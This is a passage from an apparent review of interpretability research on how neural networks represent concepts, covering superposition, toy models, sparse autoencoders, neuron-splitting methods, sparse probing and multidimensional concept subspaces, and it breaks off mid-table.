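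Any two sets of images, even random ones, will produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. On two widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

The vectors also reflect associations in the example images. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler way to compute a CAV, which makes this easier to understand. It takes the average activation of the example images and subtracts the average of all the images, example and random together. If activations are sums of concept directions, concepts that are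 equally common in both sets cancel out, and the difference contains the direction of every concept that is more common among the example images than among the random ones.

A classifier may choose a different direction from the difference of averages. For example, suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), but activations within each set have a variance of 1 on the first neuron and 4 on the second. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, divides each difference by the variance and gives (1, 0.25), because the second neuron is noisier. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two methods agree if both sets of activations are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction. Their method was 46 times faster on average than the usual classifier and led to similar explanations.

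A CAV can exist whether or not the layer has superposition, so the case for superposition depends on how many features the layer has to represent.

### Why features might share dimensions

Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts a network might need to interpret a scene, and conclude that the representation must be at least partly distributed. Elhage and colleagues explain how a network could store more features than it has neurons and still use them.

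The explanation depends on each feature being rare. A network may benefit from recognising zebras, trumpets, legal language and thousands of other things, but any one picture or sentence contains very few of them. If each feature had its own neuron, most neurons would be inactive most of the time.

It also depends on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m if we allow a fixed, small overlap. Shi and colleagues give the lower limit on that overlap, known as the Welch bound. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where d is greater than m, at least one pair must have an overlap whose size is no less than

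√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.03. Two random directions in such a space typically overlap by about the same amount.

Every overlap causes interference. If we read feature i along its own direction wᵢ, we get its strength fᵢ plus a contribution from every other active feature:

readout of i = fᵢ + Σⱼ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summing over j ≠ i

With ten other features active at strength 1, and overlaps of about 0.03 that vary in sign, the unwanted part of the readout is typically around 0.1. With a thousand active, it is around 1, as large as the signal from the feature itself. The readout is therefore usable only when activity is sparse enough to keep this interference small.

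A nonlinearity can then remove the small errors. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads the feature, subtracts 0.2 and applies a ReLU. An interference of 0.1 becomes zero, while a real signal of 1 becomes 0.8. The signal is weaker, and the network sometimes makes a mistake when several features are active at once, but it can represent many more features. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a noisy simulation of a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

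### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation by training small networks on artificial data. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so S sets the sparsity. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The same directions serve for writing and reading, since Wᵀ takes the overlap of h with each column, and b is a learned bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

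L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

One set of experiments used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without a ReLU, the model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same when all features were always present. As features became sparser, it began to store additional ones by placing pairs in opposite directions, starting with the less important features and later including the more important ones. At higher sparsity, it replaced the pairs with more crowded arrangements.

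An opposite pair lets two features share one dimension with little error if they rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are present, in which case h is zero and the decoder misses both. If the features are independent and each is present 5% of the time, both are present in 0.25% of cases, so the expected total squared error is 0.005. Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent gives an expected error of 0.05, ten times as much.

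Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains about 95% when each feature appears 5% of the time, and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a simple nonlinear readout would recover almost perfectly.

To measure the sharing, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

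Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to a length of 1 and the sum includes i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has Dᵢ = 1, while each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at particular fractions that correspond to regular shapes: ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

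"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports that the arrangement depends on which features occur together. The model tended to put features that often co-occurred at right angles, so that they did not interfere, and features that rarely did in opposite directions. When it had too little room for two features that always occurred together, it merged them into one direction for their sum. Anyone looking for both features in that layer would find only the combined one.

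None of these models had a privileged basis in h. When Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h as well, features aligned with neurons. With 10 features and 5 neurons, the neurons were monosemantic at low sparsity and became polysemantic as sparsity increased, and some models had both kinds. The theory thus also predicts conditions in which single neurons are the right units. These results are less secure because the task did not require a ReLU on h, and the trained models' neurons tended to stay in the range where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues also showed only the best of 1,000 trained models for each setting.

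*Toy Models of Superposition* also reports an experiment in which a network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, not just store and recover it. The obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When features were sparse, the trained network instead shared neurons among several features. Some neurons added unwanted positive values to an output, others cancelled these by pushing the output below zero, and the final ReLU set the negative result to zero. This extends the argument from stored features to computed ones, although only in a very small network.

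### Three concepts in two dimensions

An arrangement from the toy model shows both the strength of superposition and its limits. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, snow overlapped heavily with fur and water, because those two were already at right angles. Spacing the three evenly, at 120 degrees from each other, spreads the interference:

fur = (1, 0), water = (−0.5, 0.87), snow = (−0.5, −0.87)

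Any two of these directions have an overlap of −0.5. By the Welch bound, three directions in a plane cannot all have overlaps smaller in size than 0.5. The sign also matters, because a ReLU without a bias removes negative interference but lets positive interference through. Directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees have overlaps of the same size, but two of the three overlaps are positive.

| Strengths of fur, water, snow | Readouts | After the ReLU |
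|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | −0.5, 2.5, −2 | 0, 2.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only fur is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the readout is exact. When fur and water are both active at strength 1, the readout contains the right concepts but at half their strengths. If water is three times as strong as fur, fur disappears from the readout.

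A better decoder can recover the correct strengths in the second and third cases. If we know that at least one of the three concepts is absent, we can subtract the lowest readout from all three and multiply the results by ⅔. For the third row, subtracting −2 gives 1.5, 4.5 and 0, and multiplying by ⅔ gives the correct strengths of 1, 3 and 0. No decoder can recover the strengths in the last case, because the three directions cancel and leave the layer in the same state as if no concepts were present.

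### How much a layer can store and return

The general limits that Shi and colleagues review also depend on the decoder. Suppose a layer stores d possible features, with at most k of them active at once. For one fixed linear map to recover every such combination to within a given error, the layer's width must grow roughly with k², ignoring logarithmic factors. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with the activations needs a width of only about k log(d/k), provided the directions meet certain conditions. If k rises from 10 to 100, the required width grows roughly a hundredfold for the linear decoder and at most about tenfold for the sparse decoder.

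Both limits allow d to be very large. With k fixed, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. The number active at once is the more serious constraint, so the total number of concepts a model represents is a poor guide to how close its layers are to capacity.

Computing new features takes more neurons than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues report results by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that must output, for each of many chosen pairs of features, whether both features are present. An architecture with width m and fixed depth and numerical precision that can do this for every choice of pairs can handle at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. Storing the answers would take far fewer neurons. A network specialised for one set of pairs may also need fewer neurons, because the bound applies only to architectures that can handle every set.

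These results concern someone who knows the directions and wants the strengths. A researcher studying a trained network knows neither.

### Finding directions without labels

Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to estimate both at once. As Shi and colleagues set it out, an SAE takes a layer's activations h and computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder, which produces a long list z of strengths, most of them zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations as a sum of the columns of D, each scaled by its entry in z. U, D and the offsets b and c are learned. The columns of D are the candidate feature directions, and there are usually many more of them than neurons. Shi and colleagues call the entries of z latents, because they have not yet been shown to correspond to the network's own features.

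In its original form, the training loss has two parts:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, and λ sets the balance between them. The columns of D are fixed at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the latents.

For example, when fur and water both have strength 1 in the 120-degree layer, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The lists of strengths (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2) all rebuild this point exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The penalty favours the first list, which is the correct one, because its total is 2, while the others total 5 and 8.

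The penalty also makes active latents weaker than they should be. If a single latent should have strength 1, the loss at strength z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's strength is 0.9. Later designs reduce this shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents and setting the others to zero, with no penalty on strength.

The encoder is also a simple decoder in the sense used above, a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it can fail on combinations that a sparse search would solve. Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), following Bricken and colleagues (2023), defended this design by arguing that the network itself may be unable to use a feature that only an elaborate search can recover. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not test this argument empirically, as Shi and colleagues note.

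Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Cunningham and colleagues (2024) applied the first SAE design to language models and obtained latents that people could interpret. SAEs then grew quickly. Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, and another group trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Researchers choose the number of latents in advance, so these counts don't measure how many features a model has. Shi and colleagues cite a warning to this effect in the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of over 400 SAEs, that 30 million latents would not be evidence of 30 million features. Latents can also split one feature into several or differ between training runs. A variant of the SAE, the transcoder, imitates a layer's computation instead of its activations.

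### Evidence from trained language models

The success of SAEs is only indirect evidence for superposition, because an SAE will return a dictionary even if the layer has no superposition. Probing experiments by Gurnee and colleagues test for it more directly. In early layers of language models, they found neurons that distinguished a compound word from other word pairs containing one of its parts, but that also responded to many unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from the other combinations in the data. We would expect this pattern if features shared neurons and the network used several neurons to tell them apart. However, Gurnee and colleagues did not try to count the features, and the three neurons may represent finer features that only occur together in that compound.

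Features are easier to count at the output of a language model, where the model scores every token in its vocabulary and each token has its own direction in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, treat these tokens as the features and argue that strong superposition should make a model's loss fall in proportion to 1/m as its width m grows. Open language models gave a fitted exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This supports superposition at the output, but Liu and colleagues did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers usually look for concepts to use in explanations.

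### What the argument assumes

In the toy model, superposition requires each feature to have a single direction and a strength along it. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days and months as circles in two-dimensional subspaces, which Shi and colleagues report as a possible exception. Changing the activations within these subspaces changed the models' answers on two tasks. A single direction cannot represent a circle, but researchers disagree about whether the circle is one feature or several correlated features packed into the same subspace.

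The argument also depends on there being more features than dimensions, which a long list of concept names does not establish. A layer with 20 perpendicular directions for 20 independent properties can distinguish over a million combinations of them. "Sheep" may be one of these combinations, which later layers assemble from an animal's torso, wool and other properties. Fong and Vedaldi's comparison of concepts with channels would then overstate how many directions the layer needs, because only features that it must represent separately create pressure for superposition.

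Even if there are many such features, a network may not benefit from keeping them all. The toy model's loss falls with each feature it reconstructs, but a classifier's loss depends on its predictions, so training does less to preserve features that don't help distinguish the classes. And if the useful features are present most of the time, interference outweighs the benefit of storing more of them, and the toy model drops the less important ones.

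A wide enough layer would not need superposition, since every feature could have a direction perpendicular to the others, but its neurons might still not be monosemantic. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on models with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes led several features to share a neuron, and training with noise or a sparsity penalty could preserve this arrangement. Neurons in such a layer would be unreliable units of explanation even though there were enough of them for each feature to have its own.

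A different architecture might also remove the incentive for superposition. In an ordinary network, every additional neuron adds computation on every input, so sharing neurons among rare features saves computation. Mixture-of-experts models run only some of their neurons on each input. If the amount of computation depended only on the active neurons, giving each feature its own neuron would take no more computation than sharing. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that these models would have less superposition. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction and found none.

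## Positions in between: split neurons, small groups and subspaces

The neuron view and the direction view each combine several claims, and researchers can accept some without the others. Some researchers keep the neuron as the unit but allow it to have several meanings. Others use small combinations of neurons, or represent a concept as a plane instead of a line.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

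If a neuron responds to both dogs and mazes, different neurons in the layer below probably drive it in the two cases. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this assumption to split a neuron into "virtual neurons", ideally one for each concept. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, compute how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation.
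3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions into clusters. The centre of each cluster defines a virtual neuron.
4. For a new image, compute the same list and assign the image to the nearest centre.

The contribution of a lower neuron i to the activation Aₖ of neuron k is its own activation times the gradient:

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

In networks with ReLUs, this is a simple form of the LRP rule. Suppose neuron k receives input from four lower neurons that respond to fur, snouts, straight lines and green, with weights 1, 2, 2 and 1. A dog on a lawn activates them at 3, 2, 0 and 1, so the contributions are (3, 4, 0, 1). A hedge maze activates them at 0, 0, 3 and 2, so the contributions are (0, 0, 6, 2). Neuron k's activation is 8 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the dog from the maze, but the contributions are very different.

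Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, it separated lipstick from boars in one neuron and printed letters from orcas in another. To estimate how common such neurons are, they sorted each neuron's top images into two groups by their CLIP vectors. For a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, the images within each group were much more alike than the full set, which suggests that these neurons are polysemantic. Most of the others seemed to have a single theme.

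O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, had already split neurons in a different way. They also begin with a neuron's 100 strongest images, but they describe each image by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. A first round of clustering merges similar images until the groups are further apart than a chosen distance, which sets the number of clusters. A second round, with k-means, lets them remove outliers. They then average the activations in each cluster and scale the average to length 1, which gives a direction they call a concept vector.

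One neuron in a late layer of Inception V3, another image classifier, responded to apples, sports fields and a few net-like patterns. The method produced one direction for apples and one for sports fields, and discarded the nets because too few images showed them. A second neuron responded to underwater scenes, and the chosen distance determined whether scuba divers got their own direction. The method therefore can't determine how many concepts a neuron has, although a user can choose how finely to divide them. In a test, eight people, three of them experts, always picked out an image that did not belong to a concept and agreed with the given labels 97% of the time.

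O'Mahony and colleagues replace the neuron with the direction as the unit of explanation, and use neurons only as a starting point for finding directions. PURE gives up only the claim that a neuron has a single meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues' directions are also less specific than a CAV, because their method doesn't subtract the average of other images. The direction for apples will therefore include whatever apple pictures share with ImageNet pictures in general.

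To compare the two kinds of clustering, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were within and between clusters. In all three ResNets, PURE separated the crops better than clustering by activations did, whether they split each neuron into two, three, four or five parts. In ResNet-101, PURE did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. Clustering by activations did worse because a layer's activations can also reflect things that are irrelevant to the neuron, such as the aeroplanes and boats in pictures that activated a neuron for vegetation on the horizon. PURE uses only the contributions that drove the neuron.

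CLIP does not always evaluate these clusters correctly. One neuron appeared to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in separate groups. PURE also depends on the number of clusters the user requests. K-means will divide a monosemantic neuron in two if the user requests two clusters, and Dreyer and colleagues show neurons with three apparent themes that two clusters could not separate properly. PURE also assigns each image to a single virtual neuron, so it cannot show that an image contains both of a neuron's concepts.

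### Building the split into the network

A virtual neuron is a label for a group of images, so a researcher cannot switch it off or generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) makes both possible by replacing a polysemantic channel with three new ones.

They first look for channels that matter to two classes. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it carries more than 3% of its layer's relevance in at least three quarters of the class's training images. For each of the two classes, they then average the contributions from the layer below. They call the channel polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5. This threshold is meant to exclude channels that detect something the classes share, such as a feature common to two breeds of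 dog. One channel in ResNet-50 was relevant to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47.

The first new channel omits the original channel's incoming weights that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the second omits those that matter mainly for clocks. Weights that matter for neither in particular appear in both. To correct for this double counting, a third channel contains only these shared weights, and the network subtracts it from the sum of the other two.

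Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid the third channel by dividing the shared weights equally among the new units. For a channel with three inputs, the two schemes would look like this:

| Weights on | Clock input | Cauliflower input | Shared input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channel | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hesse and colleagues: clock channel | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hesse and colleagues: cauliflower channel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
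| Hesse and colleagues: third channel, subtracted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DUNE: clock unit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DUNE: cauliflower unit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In both schemes, the new units' weights add up to the original weights, so the weighted sum is unchanged for every input. The network then applies its nonlinearity to the total, as before. Both new units can also respond to the same image, which PURE rules out by assigning each image to one cluster.

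Hesse and colleagues tested their split on held-out images and averaged the results over all the channels they had identified as polysemantic. On images of the first class, the first new channel had 114% of the original channel's activation and the second had −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The third channel stayed near zero. The split separates the two classes well, but the method needs class labels, handles only two concepts at a time, and misses any concept that does not correspond to a class. An image generated to activate the clock channel still contained faint cauliflower patterns, possibly because the two channels share many weights.

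DUNE needs no labels. Like PURE, it clusters the contributions from the layer below, but its clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters and can leave out ambiguous cases. It also works on vision transformers. Bağcı and colleagues report that its units were about as monosemantic as those of the best existing methods, or more so, and that the network's output stayed exactly the same. Any division of the weights that adds up to the original would preserve the output, even a random one, so the evidence that a unit represents a concept has to come from the clusters and the images.

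These methods still treat the neuron as the unit whose output the rest of the network uses, and drop only the assumption that it has one meaning. In language models, researchers have also split neurons more simply, by treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

### Several names for one neuron

A neuron with several meanings can also be kept whole and described in more than one word. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe neurons with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They start with Network Dissection, which finds the labelled concept that best matches the image areas where a neuron is most active, and use the same threshold and overlap score as Net2Vec. They then extend the best concepts with AND, OR and NOT, keep the ten best formulas, and repeat.

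In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was a misleading name. Across the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, because the search can always keep the shorter formula. Even the longer formulas left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

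A formula joined by OR can describe a general concept or a list of unrelated things, and the score does not distinguish them. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. Some meaningful combinations had terms that looked unrelated at first, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which turned out to describe vertical rails, a concept missing from the labels. Their 31% is hard to compare with the few hundred neurons out of 2,048 in PURE, or with O'Mahony and colleagues' finding that most of the neurons they examined in Inception V3 were at least somewhat polysemantic. The studies used different networks and different standards for calling a neuron polysemantic.

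Mu and Andreas also found that a neuron can have a clear meaning that reflects a flaw in the model. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, one neuron responded when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it made the answer "contradiction" more likely. The better a formula described one of this model's neurons, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31).

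The main practical obstacle was that people had to mark every concept in the images. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replace the human labels with a segmentation model, which marks the parts of an image that match any words the user supplies. They also divide each neuron's activations into five ranges and search for a formula for each range, since a neuron may respond weakly to one thing and strongly to another.

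On a network that classifies birds, the new formulas for the strongest activations had an average score of 0.077. Formulas based on an existing collection of labelled scenes averaged 0.052 and included names such as "pool table", which make no sense for a bird classifier. In a study, 100 participants rated the relevance of the new formulas at 4.3 out of 5 and that of the scene-based formulas at 1.5. But the vocabulary still affects which concepts are found. On a scene classifier with human labels available, the two methods agreed on only 56% of the concepts for the strongest activations. Some disagreements were minor, such as "CD player" and "video player", while others arose because neither vocabulary had a word for the pattern.

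*NeuronScope* (2026) applies similar ideas to language models, with a system that splits a neuron's explanation into several descriptions. For one neuron in a Llama model, the descriptions were fields or attributes being accessed, certain programming keywords, and function names with their parameters. All three concern code, so this neuron may be what Gurnee and colleagues call faceted rather than polysemantic.

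*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues against assigning a whole neuron to one concept. It compares the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that activate most for each class of text. For the two classes in IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, these sets overlapped by more than 60%. The overlap is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than it seems, because a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both sets.

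### Small groups of neurons

Instead of giving one neuron several concepts, researchers can give one concept several neurons. Net2Vec had already suggested that a few channels are often enough for a visual concept. In their work on sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues made the size of the group an explicit limit. A k-sparse probe predicts whether a feature is present from at most k neurons:

p = σ(b + Σ wᵢhᵢ), summing over a set of at most k neurons

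Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset b. With k = 1, the probe uses a single neuron, and with k equal to the width of the layer, it can use any direction. The sparse probe therefore covers the range between the two main views. Researchers who use it no longer claim that one neuron is enough, but they still treat combinations close to the axes as more plausible than others.

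Choosing the neurons is the difficult part, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first shortlist the neurons whose average activation differs most between text with and without the feature. For small k, they use an algorithm that can find a provably best set. For larger k, they train a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeat.

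They applied this to over 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the compound words described earlier were often recognisable only from several polysemantic neurons together. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. The toy model of superposition would predict this, since a negative bias removes small amounts of interference.

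Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to a single kind of text, such as French, patents or Go code. One neuron was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. When Gurnee and colleagues set the smallest model's French neuron to zero, its loss on French text rose by 8%, while other text was nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so a neuron with a clear meaning may still have very little effect on a large model's output.

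On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated in single neurons, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some features may become more spread out because a larger model divides them into finer ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and online shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

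A successful probe on one neuron does not show that the neuron is dedicated to the concept, because the probe tests only whether the neuron distinguishes the examples in its dataset. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of academic papers with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and its maximum is 1.) Yet less than half of the neuron's activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

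A neuron can score almost perfectly on a balanced test for a concept and still be active mostly on other words. Suppose a neuron is active on all 100 titles in a text and on 1% of the 20,000 other words. In a balanced test with 100 titles and 100 other words, it makes about one mistake and has an F1 of 0.995. In the full text, it is active on 200 other words, so two thirds of the words it is active on are not titles. A neuron's other concepts may be rarer still, and ruling them all out would require searching billions of words.

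If three neurons together predict a feature well but none does so alone, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female footballers, whom a model could recognise from separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". "Athlete" might likewise be the sum of neurons for individual sports. Researchers can identify the athlete case by checking whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete, but this check does not work for the footballers, because all three neurons should be active together.

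A probe can also leave out neurons that matter, because if two neurons carry the same information, the sparsest probe needs only one of them. A neuron can predict a concept well without the network using it, so Gurnee and colleagues separately tested neurons by setting them to zero. Circuit researchers group neurons by the behaviour they produce rather than by a concept they predict.

The results still support treating the neuron axes as somewhat special. For compound words, the best single neurons predicted the feature better than the best of an equal number of random combinations of neurons. If the layer had no preferred axes, both should have done about equally well.

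### Concepts with more than one dimension

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something larger, whereas the direction view usually assumes that a concept needs only one direction. The paper orders the possible definitions from most to least restrictive: single neurons, perpendicular directions, arbitrary directions and subspaces of any dimension.

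To find the subspaces, the method collects activations from many image positions and expresses each one as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Activations in the same subspace can be built from one another, so these combinations show which activations to group together. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, then gives each group a set of axes. Whatever the concepts do not cover becomes one additional, unnamed subspace.

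The method is designed for the last hidden layer, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations. Vielhaben and colleagues split the activation vector φ into one part φˡ for each subspace, and the relevance of a concept is its part's contribution to the score:

φ · w = φ¹ · w + φ² · w + …

Suppose the layer has three neurons. "Wing" is the plane of the first two axes, "sky" is the line along (0, 1, 1), and an image has the activations (2, 3, 1). The only way to split these activations between the two concepts is (2, 2, 0) for wing and (0, 1, 1) for sky. If the class weights are w = (1, 2, −1), wing contributes 6 and sky contributes 1. These relevances add up to the full score of 7, as they do for neurons, even though the two concepts are not perpendicular.

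This additive split is unique only if the dimensions of all the subspaces add up to the number of neurons and no subspace overlaps with the space that the others span together. The method therefore drops the direction view's assumptions that a concept has one dimension and that a layer can hold more concepts than neurons.

Vielhaben and colleagues found that they needed far fewer subspaces than single directions to account for a given share of the model's predictions, which they consider an advantage because it makes the explanation shorter. However, a plane covers more of the layer than a line does, so fewer should be needed. A single subspace as large as the layer would account for all the predictions without explaining any of them. A shorter list is therefore an improvement only if each subspace still has one recognisable meaning.

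A stronger reason to use subspaces would be a feature that cannot be divided into separate directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues used a test based on sparse autoencoders to look for such features. They call a feature irreducible if, roughly, it cannot be split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The test found the circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

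A circle suits calculations that wrap around. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each is about 51 degrees from the next, and adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees, whether from Monday to Wednesday or from Saturday to Monday. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, going from Saturday to Monday would require a jump back to the start. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used their circles for this kind of addition. They also report that the circles reflected time as a continuous quantity. On this account, the direction view correctly holds that concepts need not align with neurons, but its assumption that each concept is a single strength along a line is wrong.

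Later experiments cast doubt on the continuous part of this account. In *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), the model was least sensitive to disturbances of its activations at seven points around the ring, one at each weekday. Moving the activations along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Moving them off the ring, along part of the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Models may still use the plane to add days. But if each weekday has its own direction within the plane, the circle may be seven overlapping features rather than one two-dimensional feature, and ordinary superposition could account for it.

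## What counts as the finest unit, and whether exact reconstruction favours neurons

Whether the weekday circle is one two-dimensional feature or seven overlapping ones depends partly on how finely an explanation should divide a layer. Two arguments for using neurons are that they are the finest units available without fitting anything and that they reconstruct the layer's activations exactly. Other choices of unit share these advantages, so both arguments are weaker than they look.

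### Number of units and specificity of concepts

"Granularity" can mean the number of units in a layer or how specific each unit's concept is. By number, subspaces and clusters of neurons are the coarsest, followed by single neurons and then by dictionaries with more directions than the layer has neurons. Vielhaben and colleagues described the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons, with about five subspaces per class. *NeurFlow* (2025) sorts selected neurons into groups that respond to similar things and has a multimodal language model name each group.

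Achtibat and colleagues' claim that neurons have the highest granularity is therefore right only for units that require no fitting. Even among those, a random rotation of the axes gives as many units as there are neurons, 2,048, without using any data.

A large number of units does not guarantee specific concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of a neuron whose best description is "((Cat AND White) OR Dog)". This polysemantic neuron responds to white cats as well as every dog, so its concept is less specific than "dog", even though the unit is a single neuron. A neuron's description also depends on the vocabulary. La Rosa and Gilpin let users supply separate word lists, for example for objects, parts and colours, and the search picks the level of detail that best matches each neuron.

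Wide dictionaries have a similar problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) arranges the latents of a sparse autoencoder into parents and children, but a child is not always a more specific kind of its parent. The paper also examines the overlap between pairs of latents. In 7 of 37 cases, a language model identified nothing in common between the two latents, yet their overlap was a clean concept. A combination of units can thus be more specific than any unit in the dictionary.

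Some methods increase specificity only where someone needs it. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) finds a small number of directions for each class. If one of them is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of image crops that express it most strongly and repeats the search in an earlier layer, because later layers merge concepts from the same class that may still be separate earlier on. In experiments with people, the sub-concepts were more coherent than the original concept.

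### Two exact accounts of the same prediction

Dreyer and colleagues chose neurons for PCX partly because they reconstruct the activations exactly, but directions that form the columns of any invertible matrix U do the same. Their strengths for an activation vector a are v = U⁻¹a, and multiplying v by U returns a.

Suppose a layer has activations a = (3, 1) and output weights w = (2, −1). The output is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so the first neuron contributes +6 and the second −1. If we instead describe the layer by the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the activations split into (2, 2) along the first direction and (1, −1) along the second. Multiplying each part by the weights gives contributions of +2 and +3.

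| Contribution to the output | Through neuron 1 | Through neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | +4 | −2 | +2 |
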